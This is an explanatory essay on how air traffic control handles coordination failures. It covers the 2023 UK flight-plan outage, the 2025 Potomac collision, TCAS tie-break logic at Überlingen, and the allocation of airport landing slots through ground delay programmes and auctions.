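Central control can fail in two ways. The centre may stop working, as happened in the UK in 2023 and in the United States in 2026. Or it may keep working but hand the job of keeping aircraft apart to someone who can't do it, as happened near Washington in 2025.

On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, the UK lost its automatic flight-plan processing. The official inquiry, the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), traced the fault to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline's plan was valid, and the European flight-planning system added waypoints (named points along a route) to it, as usual. The British software then searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, but accepted only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan.

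The software rejected the first two candidates because they were among the additions. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match and calculated that the flight would leave the UK before entering it. It treated the data as corrupt and shut down, as designed, to keep bad data from reaching controllers.

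The backup took over, processed the same plan and shut down too. All of this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, which protected it against a hardware fault. But it ran the same software, so it produced the same output from the same input, like the identical computers in the climb-or-descend problem.

The operator's design documents required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer missed this logic when writing the code. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without exposing the gap. Restarting it didn't help, because a separate messaging system kept each plan in a queue until the software had processed it. The messaging system therefore resent the faulty plan at every reconnection. The operator's engineers waited more than four hours before contacting the manufacturer, which estimates that it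 found the solution within 30 minutes.

Automatic processing had handled 700 to 800 flight plans an hour in busy periods, but staff typing at seven terminals could manage only about 60. Two fallbacks kept the remaining traffic safe. First, the system already held four hours of processed flight data, and staff concentrated on keeping the entries for airborne flights up to date. Second, the operator and EUROCONTROL restricted departures to what the staff could handle. They allowed 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. They could not restrict flights from outside Europe and its neighbours, or aircraft already on their way.

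The inquiry found no reported safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. However, the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

The operator defended letting one plan stop the whole system. It argued that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and that skipping a message could corrupt later updates to the same flight. The CAA panel still thought the system should have set the plan aside. The panel has the better case, at least for the backup, because giving it the same plan could only produce the same result, even if the main system was right to stop. The manufacturer agreed with hindsight that the design should have prevented this. The panel accepted that a full manual backup would be a poor investment. The operator estimated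 that 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, could replace only 80 per cent of the automatic capacity, and they would make more mistakes.

### The American grounding of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States. *Entire US Airspace Shut Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the transport secretary as saying that a communication problem had hit all the centres that control en-route traffic. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding in 25 years.

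Some people suspected an AI route-planning tool, which the FAA had extended nationwide days earlier. The tool's maker denied any connection, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that officials had no evidence of a cyberattack. The Week's *FAA* (2026) attributes the grounding to an upgrade.

The fallback was again to keep aircraft on the ground, where they need no separation. This works quickly and requires very little information, so it is a good response when people at the centre no longer know what they can rely on. It doesn't help flights already in the air, whose crews still need working radios and procedures agreed in advance.

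When a central system fails, the disruption also lasts much longer than the fault, because cancelled flights leave aircraft and crews in the wrong cities. The FAA lifted the ground stop in under five hours, but airlines cancelled nearly 18,000 flights, according to Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*. After the British failure, some passengers did not get home until the end of the week.

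### Separation by sight near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on board died. Radar and radios were working and the controller was at his post, but he had given the helicopter's crew the task of keeping the aircraft apart.

The procedure is called pilot-applied visual separation. A pilot reports seeing another aircraft and asks to keep clear of it, and the controller agrees. At Reagan, controllers otherwise had to keep helicopters and airliners 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so the pilot decides how close is safe. A published helicopter route ran close to the approach path for one of the runways, so applying the normal distances would have meant constantly holding helicopters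 back or sending airliners around for another landing attempt. Visual separation saved the controllers a great deal of work and became their main way of separating helicopters from airliners in good weather.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was 6.5 nautical miles away. He said it was "circling" to a different runway from most arrivals, but the crew did not receive the word "circling". The instructor pilot immediately reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. Five aeroplanes were approaching in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong one.

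The conflict alert sounded 26 seconds before impact. Controllers at Reagan heard such alerts often, and in the half hour before the collision they sounded in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. He responded to this one within about six seconds by asking whether the helicopter's crew had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. At that moment, someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again said that he had the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. The controller never warned the jet's crew, who saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

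ICAO's condition for such a hand-over is that both parties know what will end it. That did not help here, because the crew thought they could see the jet and the controller had no way to check. He was also likely to watch the two aircraft less closely once he believed someone else was watching them. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered such calls before he had seen distant traffic. The practice had worked so often that neither side had much reason to question it.

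Looking more carefully would not have been a reliable remedy. Modelling based on the Lincoln Laboratory trials suggests that, when two aircraft close at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot has seen the other aircraft reaches 85 per cent only 12 seconds before impact. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to react. The Washington crews were closing at about 200 knots, at night, against city lights.

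The NTSB listed as the leading causes the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, its failure to review the route or act on warnings, and the system's heavy reliance on visual separation. It also blamed the combined controller jobs, although enough staff were on duty to split them. The supervisor who could have ordered the split had been supervising for more than two hours without a break. One controller was also covering two workstations when two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002.

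The helicopter was also flying above the route's maximum height, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet too low. Errors of that size were within the permitted tolerances, so safety should never have depended on such a small vertical gap.

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations. It asked the FAA to design helicopter routes with vertical separation from approach paths, limit supervisors' time on duty, make towers record why they combine positions, and give controllers alerts that reflect how severe a conflict is. It also recommended regular training on the limits of visual separation, and equipment that detects blocked radio calls. Training seems the weakest of these measures, since it still relies on people who may be unable to see the other aircraft. The FAA had already imposed a fixed rule in March 2025 by removing the relevant stretch of the helicopter route from its charts.

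Keeping other flights on the ground could not have helped two aircraft that were already seconds apart. The last safeguard was the jet's TCAS, which announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. It issued no resolution advisory because its designers had disabled those near the ground.

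## Collision-avoidance computers and the rule that breaks ties

When two aircraft with TCAS meet well above the ground, their computers have to solve the climb-or-descend problem within seconds and without a controller.

Airlines and governments began working on a collision-avoidance device after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS, designs from the next two decades failed partly because they would have given too many false alarms near busy airports. Congress made the equipment compulsory after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. Passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats had to carry it in US airspace by the end of 1993, and Europe began requiring it in 2000.

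### From radio reply to instruction

In the best-documented example, TCAS worked as designed but the aircraft still collided. On 1 July 2002, a cargo Boeing 757 and a passenger Tupolev 154 converged at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), includes data from the Tupolev's TCAS computer, which had also stored some of the Boeing's TCAS data.

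TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before a reply arrives gives the distance, a directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply contains the altitude. TCAS does this without ground radar or the aircraft's navigation equipment, but it depends on the other aircraft's transponder. Both aircraft in the 2006 collision over the Amazon carried TCAS, but the business jet's transponder had stopped working without its crew realising, which hid the jet from the airliner's TCAS and put the jet's own TCAS on standby.

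From successive replies, TCAS works out how fast the distance is shrinking and estimates the time left:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

At 21:34:56 (all times are UTC), the Boeing and the Tupolev were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives 36 seconds, and they collided 36 seconds later. John Morrel, an American scientist, proposed this measure of time to collision in 1956. Time is a better trigger for an alert than distance because an aircraft 5 nautical miles away arrives in 20 seconds if it is closing at 900 knots but in a minute at 300. TCAS also estimates when the two aircraft will be at the same height.

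Above 20,000 feet, the first alert comes about 48 seconds before closest approach. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre. Most of these alerts lead to nothing more. If the threat remains, a resolution advisory follows about 35 seconds before closest approach. Both alerts come later at lower altitudes.

TCAS produces the advisory by choosing a direction and then a strength. It favors a direction that doesn't take the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude. The usual instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, and TCAS assumes that the pilot will start within 5 seconds and accelerate vertically at a quarter of g. Reaching 1,500 feet a minute from level flight then takes about 3 more seconds. A pilot who responds this way moves the aircraft about 740 feet in 36 seconds, so two aircraft moving in opposite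 directions end up nearly 1,500 feet apart.

TCAS reassesses the advisory every second. It can strengthen the advisory to a climb or descent of 2,500 feet a minute, weaken it or reverse its direction, and it announces "Clear of conflict" once the threat has passed.

### When both computers choose the same direction

As soon as one computer chooses a direction, it sends the other a message that limits what the other can choose. If it has chosen to climb, the message means "do not pass above me". A computer that receives such a message before choosing takes the opposite direction. EUROCONTROL points out that "coordination", the usual name for this, is a little misleading, because each computer just sends the direction it has chosen and doesn't negotiate.

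Two computers usually identify each other as threats at slightly different moments, so the first to choose a direction determines the other's. Often the second never has to choose. EUROCONTROL's monitoring found that only one aircraft received an advisory in 80 per cent of encounters, and both did in 16 per cent.

Occasionally, both computers choose in the same second, before either message has arrived. Then they need a tie-break rule, and TCAS uses the transponder's address, a 24-bit number that identifies the aircraft. The Boeing's address was 894012 and the Tupolev's was 154F38. These are in hexadecimal, which counts in sixteens, and are equal to 8,994,834 and 1,396,536 in ordinary numbers. Suppose both computers had chosen to climb at the same moment:

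1. Each sends the other the message "do not pass above me".
2. Each receives a message that forbids the direction it has just chosen.
3. The Tupolev has the lower address, so its computer keeps its choice and its pilots continue to climb.
4. The Boeing has the higher address, so its computer reverses. About a second after "Climb, climb", its pilots hear "Descend, descend NOW".

The address gives otherwise identical computers different roles, just as telephone users in Oberlin had different roles depending on who made the original call. Letting the aircraft with the higher address keep its choice would have worked equally well, so the rule is a convention in Lewis's sense. It requires every aircraft to have a different address. It also ignores which aircraft could more easily change direction, but with half a minute left, deciding immediately is more important than finding the best answer.

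The rule settles one pair at a time. Three aircraft at the same height cannot each take a different direction, because the only choices are up and down. TCAS may then instruct one aircraft to pass above both of the others, or to stay between them. EUROCONTROL puts such cases at less than 1 per cent of advisories, but they would be more common in denser traffic. According to the FAA, engineers designed TCAS for up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, about a tenth of the highest density in the Metropolis simulations.

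### Überlingen, second by second

The computers on the Boeing and the Tupolev issued their advisories at the same moment. The Boeing was 25 to 50 feet lower, so both computers calculated that it should descend and the Tupolev should climb, without needing the address rule.

The controller in Zurich, who was working alone, had not noticed that the aircraft were converging. He had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend and keep them properly separated, but he gave the instruction a minute late.

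| Time | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic. The copilot has just left his seat. | TCAS announces traffic. The crew have been following the Boeing on their display for over a minute. |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The instructor, who is in command, orders the descent before the message ends. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the captain to descend. | TCAS instructs the crew to climb, just as the pilot pushes the nose down. |
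| 21:34:58 | The captain has switched off the autopilot and is starting down. | |
| 21:34:59 | | A copilot with no duties on this flight points out the instruction to climb. The instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats his instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster. | |
| 21:35:13 | | The controller reports the other aircraft ahead to the right. It is ahead to the left. |
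| 21:35:19 | The crew report a "TCAS descent". The controller doesn't hear it. | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster. The copilot points this out too. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend while the Boeing's crew followed a TCAS advisory to descend. The controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev's crew could also have avoided the collision by staying level. The Boeing descended about 1,100 feet, and even the ordinary response to its first advisory would have taken it about 700 feet below them.

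The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any advisories. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent didn't appear on it until 21:35:24. By then he had moved to a second workstation to handle another aircraft because he thought he had solved the problem.

The BFU believes the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. When the advisory came, they had already begun a manoeuvre that seemed to deal with the danger. The controller then repeated his instruction and told them the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, which made descending seem right. The crew had studied TCAS in a classroom and on the ground in an aircraft, but had never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised with it in a simulator, but their exercises didn't include a controller contradicting TCAS.

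### Several rulebooks and no clear order

The Tupolev's crew could have found support for either choice in the documents that applied to them or explained their equipment.

| Document | On following TCAS | What left room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO's rules of the air | Having right of way doesn't excuse a pilot from avoiding a collision, including by following TCAS | Doesn't cover a contradiction between TCAS and a controller |
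| ICAO's flight procedures | Advisories are there to assist pilots | Leaves pilots their "best judgement and full authority" |
| ICAO's technical standards | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory | Clear, but in a volume mainly for engineers |
| The manufacturer's guide | Pilots must follow an advisory that conflicts with a clearance, except in an emergency | Describes TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control |
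| The Tupolev's flight manual | Prohibits manoeuvring against an advisory | Ranks controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one |

The word "backup" was especially unhelpful. Engineers meant that TCAS takes over when separation has failed, but a pilot could reasonably think it meant a system to use when no controller is available. Another passage in the Tupolev's manual described TCAS in almost exactly that way. European guidance addressed the contradiction and told pilots to follow TCAS, but it was not legally binding on either operator.

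The BFU listed both the crew's descent and the inconsistent regulations among the causes, which seems fair. The crew broke the categorical ban in the Tupolev's own manual, and that is the best argument against blaming the documents. But the same manual gave them a reason to trust the controller, and they had only seconds to decide which passage mattered more.

Russia had published a fourth possible rule, its own version of right of way for aircraft converging at the same height. A pilot who sees the other aircraft on the left descends, and one who sees it on the right climbs. The rule decides who climbs and who descends by the same left-right difference as the ordinary converging rule. At Überlingen it would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, the reverse of what TCAS chose. German rules applied there, and the BFU found that right of way had no practical significance in the dark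 at that closing speed. Nothing suggests that the crew were applying the Russian rule. But two good tie-break rules can still produce a collision if each aircraft follows a different one.

### Why neither computer reversed

Both aircraft had TCAS version 7.0, which could reverse an advisory if the other aircraft's movements were defeating it. A reversal at Überlingen would have sent the Boeing up and let the Tupolev continue down. Version 7.0 allowed one only under these conditions:

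- The new direction had to promise more vertical distance at closest approach than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in height, in the new direction.
- At least 9 seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least 4 seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

The time limits left a window of about 23 seconds, from 21:35:05 to 21:35:28. But both aircraft were descending, the Tupolev faster at first, and the Boeing caught up after its second advisory. They never got 100 feet apart in the required direction, so the second condition failed throughout.

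The designers set these conditions because pilots who heard "climb", then "descend", then "climb" again would soon stop trusting the equipment. But the height condition also blocked needed reversals when both aircraft were climbing or both were descending at nearly the same rate, which is likely when one crew obeys TCAS and the other obeys a controller.

The address rule added another difficulty. To prevent two computers from reversing at once, TCAS normally lets only the aircraft with the lower address start a reversal of this kind, and the other must then follow. At Überlingen, the Tupolev had the lower address, so only its computer could start the reversal, but its crew were not following that computer's instructions.

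### A clear order of priority and a better reversal

The same thing had nearly happened 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller told the crew of a Boeing 747 over Japan to descend just as their TCAS told them to climb. They obeyed the controller, while the crew of a DC-10 descended as their own TCAS instructed. Both crews made late, violent manoeuvres that prevented a collision between the aircraft, which carried 677 people in total, but 100 people on the 747 were injured.

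Three months after Überlingen, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller had told them, and that is now the rule. Under EUROCONTROL's guidance, pilots must respond at once and never manoeuvre against the advisory. They may decline to follow it only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating an aircraft once it leaves its clearance to follow TCAS.

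Giving TCAS priority makes sense because the two computers communicate with each other, and the controller may not know which advisories they have issued. A controller who knows can avoid interfering, but that depends on the pilot reporting the advisory. The Boeing's pilots reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, because the captain was flying alone at first and the radio channel was busy. The BFU therefore also recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically.

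The priority rule relies on pilots remembering it under pressure. In the five years after Überlingen, analysts found eight more cases in European airspace in which aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically while TCAS failed to reverse its instructions. Engineers therefore changed the software as well.

A modification called CP 112 existed before the accident. EUROCONTROL's specialists simulated the Überlingen encounter with it and found that TCAS would have reversed its instruction, giving enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed the new one. However, an early form of the fix helped in only about half of the relevant cases because it kept the address rule. Whether a crew obeys TCAS is unrelated to the aircraft's address, so the computer that needs to start the reversal has the lower address only about half the time.

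Version 7.1, which US standards-setters approved in 2008, bypasses the address rule in these encounters. It looks for two aircraft that are converging in height and staying within 100 feet of each other despite an advisory. If at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain, it reverses the obeying crew's instruction and changes the other crew's advisory to match what they are already doing. It can reverse an advisory in the same way when the other aircraft has no TCAS.

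At Überlingen, the earliest such reversal would have come at 21:35:06, 26 seconds before the collision. A prompt response would have turned the Boeing's descent into a climb within about 7 seconds. By a rough calculation, it would have passed more than 1,000 feet above the Tupolev. The obedient crew have to make the extra manoeuvre because they are the only ones whose behaviour the computers can still influence.

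Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old instruction always meant "climb or descend more slowly", but some pilots misunderstood it and climbed or descended faster. A study of French airspace in 2004 and 2005 found 15 such responses. Europe made version 7.1 compulsory for larger aircraft from 1 December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen.

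### How much protection TCAS gives

Engineers measure the benefit of TCAS with a risk ratio, which is the collision risk with TCAS divided by the risk without it. Modelling gives a logic risk ratio of 4.9 per cent, or about a twentyfold reduction in risk. A logic risk ratio measures the effect of the computer's decisions, assuming that pilots carry them out as the designers expect. The remaining risk includes some collisions that TCAS itself would cause. The FAA's safety studies also found that TCAS would induce a few near-collisions while reducing the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without TCAS.

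Pilots often don't respond as the designers expect. In European radar data, the aircraft's vertical speed matched what the initial advisory called for in only 55 per cent of cases after 8 seconds and 54 per cent after 12. The expected response takes about 8 seconds: 5 to react and about 3 to reach 1,500 feet a minute. The later check gives slower pilots more time, so the figure should have risen if slowness were the main problem. Some pilots may have caught up while others drifted out of the required range, or the same pilots may have failed both checks.

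A failed check doesn't mean that the pilot ignored TCAS. A response can be late, too weak, too strong, absent or in the wrong direction, and some of these are much more dangerous than others. The Boeing at Überlingen would almost certainly have failed the 8-second check, yet the BFU judged that its crew had reacted correctly. According to stored TCAS data, the aircraft was descending at less than 400 feet a minute at 8 seconds and took about 12 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute.

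The risk ratio also concerns encounters that could end in a collision, whereas the compliance figures come from radar data on every advisory, most of which arise in much safer situations. EUROCONTROL reports that in over two-thirds of cases in Europe, the aircraft still had their normal separation when the advisory came. A pilot who can see that the other aircraft is levelling off may respond half-heartedly because the advisory seems unnecessary, but still respond fully when an advisory seems necessary.

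To estimate how much compliance could matter, suppose that TCAS gave its full protection in 55 per cent of dangerous encounters and none in the rest. The overall risk ratio would be 0.55 × 4.9 + 0.45 × 100, or about 48 per cent, so TCAS would reduce the risk about twofold instead of twentyfold. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a weak or late response still helps and one aircraft's response may be enough, although a response in the wrong direction can be worse than none. The real benefit probably lies between the two figures, and better pilot responses might increase it more than better software would.

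Experience with earlier versions also suggests caution about models that assume ideal pilots. The FAA's early studies found that 90 per cent of advisories would need a height change of less than 300 feet. In service, pilots often climbed or descended much further, which disrupted controllers' work, and version 7.0 had to address this. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can now fly the advisory, which eliminates the delay from the pilot's reaction time.

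### ACAS X: choosing by expected cost

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, including the conditions for a reversal. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a large table of numbers instead. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and other versions are for drones.

Engineers start with a statistical model of how aircraft move and assign a penalty to each undesirable outcome. A collision has the largest penalty, but there are also penalties for unnecessary alerts, reversals and advisories that direct a pilot through the other aircraft's altitude. The engineers then use dynamic programming to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, allowing for what may happen afterwards, and store the results in the table. In flight, the computer's measurements are never exact, so it estimates the range of positions and speeds the other aircraft might have and looks up the best action,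 which may be to do nothing.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000,000 points, an advisory carries a penalty of 100, and an advisory would remove nearly all the risk. If the chance of collision without an advisory is 1 in 1,000, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 1,000 points, so the computer should issue the advisory. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, the expected penalty is only 50 points, so it should not. Developers can make the equipment more or less cautious by changing the penalties, without rewriting a set of interlocking rules. The drawback is that a flawed model or badly chosen penalties can lead to bad advisories, so developers test the table on large numbers of simulated encounters, including kinds too rare to observe often in real traffic.

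ACAS Xa can choose differently from TCAS, but it has to announce its choice by exchanging the same kind of restrictions with other aircraft, and it uses the same address rule. If an ACAS Xa aircraft and an older TCAS aircraft both choose to climb at the same moment, the one with the higher address reverses, whichever system it carries. Airlines can therefore replace their equipment gradually. According to EUROCONTROL's guide, ACAS Xa was approved for European airspace in March 2025, but some components still needed approval and it was unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly there.

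## Negotiation: trading slots and bargaining over routes

Airlines bargain mainly over landing times, and they often have hours to do it, whereas collision-avoidance computers have no time to bargain. When fog or storms reduce the number of aircraft an airport can land, the FAA starts a ground delay programme. It gives each inbound flight a later landing slot and holds the flight at its departure airport, because waiting on the ground is safer and cheaper than circling near the destination. Liu and Hansen report in *Ground Delay Program Decision-making using Multiple Criteria* that the eight US airports that used these programmes most had 624 of them in 2006, which affected 167,584 flights.

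### How a ground delay programme shares out slots

Ball, Hoffman and Vossen (2002), in *Optimization and Mediated Bartering Models for Ground Delay Programs*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. The FAA divides the reduced capacity into slots.
2. It lists the flights in order of their original scheduled arrival times and gives each the first free slot it can use. This is rationing by schedule.
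3. Each slot belongs to an airline, not to a particular flight. Airlines can therefore cancel flights and rearrange the others among their own slots.
4. Cancellations and late aircraft leave gaps, and a computer fills them by moving other flights up. This is compression.

Suppose an airport normally lands an aircraft every five minutes, but fog lengthens the gap to ten. Airlines A and B have two flights each, and A cancels its first.

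| Flight | Scheduled arrival | Slot after rationing | Slot after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 4:00 | 4:00 | 4:00 |
| A1 | 4:05 | 4:10 | Cancelled |
| B2 | 4:10 | 4:20 | 4:10 |
| A2 | 4:15 | 4:30 | 4:20 |

The cancellation frees the 4:10 slot. The computer first looks for another of A's flights to fill it, but A2 cannot arrive before 4:15. It then looks at other airlines' flights and moves B2 up from 4:20. In return, A receives B2's old slot, which A2 can use. The swap fills a slot that would otherwise have gone unused, and A2 and B2 both land ten minutes earlier.

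Compression lets two airlines trade slots without revealing what their flights are worth or even speaking to each other. This matters because competitors who settle their schedules together may also find ways to avoid competing, a risk the U.S. Department of Justice has warned about. The department also says that each airline would accept a joint settlement only if it left that airline better off. Compression meets that condition because it never takes away a slot that its owner can use.

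Rationing by schedule is also fair between flights in a precise sense. Ball and colleagues proved that it makes the longest delay as short as possible and imposes it on as few flights as possible, then does the same for the next-longest delay, and so on. But airlines can still fare unequally. For example, the FAA exempts some flights from distant airports, so an airline with mostly short routes may bear more of the delay.

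### Why airlines used to keep quiet

Before 1998, the FAA used a procedure called Grover Jack, which ordered flights by their latest estimated arrival times and gave no slots to cancelled flights. An airline that reported a cancellation could therefore lose the slot.

Suppose thicker fog leaves the same four flights with slots at 4:00, 4:15, 4:30 and 4:45, and A knows in advance that it will cancel A1. If A reports this before the FAA assigns the slots, B2 gets 4:15 and A2 gets 4:30. If A doesn't report it, A1 gets 4:15, and A can later put A2 in that slot and land it on time. Reporting the cancellation therefore delays A2 by 15 minutes. Under rationing by schedule, A owns the 4:15 slot whether or not it has reported the cancellation, so it has no reason to delay the report.

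Airlines also had a reason to hide delays under Grover Jack. Suppose a mechanical fault delays a flight by an hour, and fog delays the other flights by an hour. Grover Jack would have moved the flight back an hour in the queue and then added the hour for fog. Under rationing by schedule, the flight keeps its place in the queue, and the aircraft can be repaired while it waits.

In the example with thicker fog, A's silence only shifts delay from one airline to the other. But if an airline had no other flight to put in the slot, its silence could leave the slot empty, and the FAA was planning for aircraft that would never arrive. *The Outlook for Summer Air Travel* (Krakowski and Reynolds, 2008), US government testimony to Congress, gives competition as another reason for secrecy. The new slot rules were part of a programme called collaborative decision making, in which airlines send the FAA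 their schedule changes and see the same demand forecast as the FAA.

### Measured savings

Ball, Hoffman and colleagues (2000), in *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management*, evaluated the first 18 months. On average, the airlines' messages let the FAA learn of a cancellation 48 minutes before the scheduled departure, when it would otherwise have learned 29 minutes after.

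Compression ran 1,385 times in 539 ground delay programmes and removed 12.7 per cent of the planned delay, or about 3.17 million minutes. Airlines could have saved roughly half of that by rearranging their own flights, as the old procedures allowed. The other half required swaps between airlines and was worth about $39.6 million at $25 a minute. These are savings in planned ground delay, and flights may have spent some of the saved time waiting in the air.

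United Airlines estimated that it saved 11,000 minutes in the first six weeks, worth $3–4 million. That is at least $270 a minute, more than ten times the standard figure. The airline may have overestimated its savings, but the gap is plausible if much of the benefit came from choosing which flights to delay, since delaying an aircraft full of connecting passengers costs far more than delaying a nearly empty one.

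In 2007, the FAA automated the search for slots at risk of going unused. Krakowski and Reynolds put the first-year savings at 1.1 million minutes and $27 million.

In Europe, airlines mostly swap slots among their own flights. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU partnership for modernising air traffic control, estimates in *Air traffic flow management slot swapping* (2014) that 100 to 200 swaps take place each day. In a seven-week trial of a tool that finds useful swaps, airlines made 199 requests, and only 5 per cent were rejected. They reported saving an average of €4,600 to €4,900 per swap. These swaps mainly move delay to flights where it costs less, so the European figures can't be compared with the minutes that compression saved in the United States.

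European airlines also had a reason not to disclose cancellations, because the freed slot usually went to a different airline. The new tool lets them give the slot to one of their own flights. OPSGROUP, an association for flight-operations staff, explains that both flights in a swap must belong to the same operator and fall under the same traffic restriction. An operator with only one affected flight therefore has nothing to swap. Larger operators may gain a great deal from setting their own priorities. The University of Westminster's *Better air traffic control means lower carbon emissions* reports that EUROCONTROL estimated, from a trial at Zurich, that letting operators do this could cut delay costs by more than 40 per cent.

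Airlines could also trade on more flexible terms. Vossen (2004) gives the example of an airline that offers to cancel one flight only if another can move up. In the first example above, A could offer to cancel A1 only if A2 gets the 4:20 slot, so it would not risk giving up A1 without getting the slot.

### Slot auctions

Rationing by schedule favours whoever already has good times in the schedule. At congested airports, those times are valuable in themselves, and established airlines hold most of them. Krakowski and Reynolds describe how US airlines could keep a slot by using it at least 80 per cent of the time, and how some replaced one large aircraft with several small ones to hold more slots than they needed. The extra flights kept competitors out and used runway capacity without carrying more passengers.

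In 2008, the US government proposed to auction slots at New York's three main airports. Existing operators could have kept 90 per cent or more of the slots, but airlines objected that they would have to pass the cost on in fares, and small communities feared losing their flights to New York, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Airline Slot Auction Rules and Related Litigation Head Toward Termination*. The argument about fares is weaker, because if the number of flights stays the same, an airline can already charge whatever passengers will pay, so the price of a slot should come mostly out of its profits. Small communities had more reason to worry, because an airline that has to pay for a slot will want to use it on its most profitable route.

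The auctions failed for a legal reason. *Department of Transportation, Federal Aviation Administration* (2008), from GAO, Congress's spending watchdog, found that the FAA had no statutory authority to hold them at LaGuardia. A court suspended the LaGuardia rule that December (Federal Register, 2009), and the FAA later withdrew it. The wider dispute continues, and in September 2026 the airports' trade association called for reform of the global slot system, which is more than 50 years old (TTR Weekly, *ACI World challenges airport slot system*, 2026).

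Even a lawful auction is hard to design. *Competitive Equilibria in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers* (2018) points out that a take-off slot is useful only with a landing slot at the destination. Airlines therefore need to bid for packages of slots, and the auctioneer must search a very large number of combinations.

Airlines may also misreport what a slot is worth to them. When an authority sells a single slot, it can prevent this by charging the winner the second-highest bid. If a slot is worth $5,000 to one airline and $3,000 to its only rival, the first airline pays $3,000 for any bid above that amount, so it gains nothing by understating its value. *Egalitarian and Congestion Aware Truthful Airport Slot Allocation Mechanism* (2021) proposes a more elaborate auction that also rewards truthful bids and protects flights to remote cities.

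Truthful trading is harder when an airline is the seller, because both sides can misreport. Suppose a slot is worth $3,000 to its owner and $5,000 to another airline. Neither airline would gain by misreporting if the buyer paid the seller's reported value and the seller received the buyer's. The buyer would then pay $3,000 and the seller would receive $5,000, so someone else would have to cover the $2,000 difference.

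Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy*, adapted a well-known economics theorem to show that this problem also affects trading with artificial credits. No such market can always put slots to their most valuable use while also making honesty the best strategy, leaving every participant at least as well off as before, and avoiding a deficit. The organiser could cover a deficit by creating more credits, but that would dilute the holdings of airlines that didn't trade.

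Kim and colleagues designed a market that guarantees the last two properties but only approximates honesty. Suppose an airline holds five slots in an hour when capacity falls from 52 landings to 39. Its fair share is now 3.75 slots. The price rises until the airlines want no more slots than are available. If the airline then takes four, it pays for a quarter of a slot. If it takes three, it earns credits for three-quarters of a slot, which it can spend later that day.

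Credits help small operators that could not outbid a large airline in cash, but a large airline can still influence the price. To limit this, the researchers divide the airlines into groups, let each group find its own price, and apply the lowest to everyone. This only partly solves the problem, because one airline's bids can have more effect on the price in a small group.

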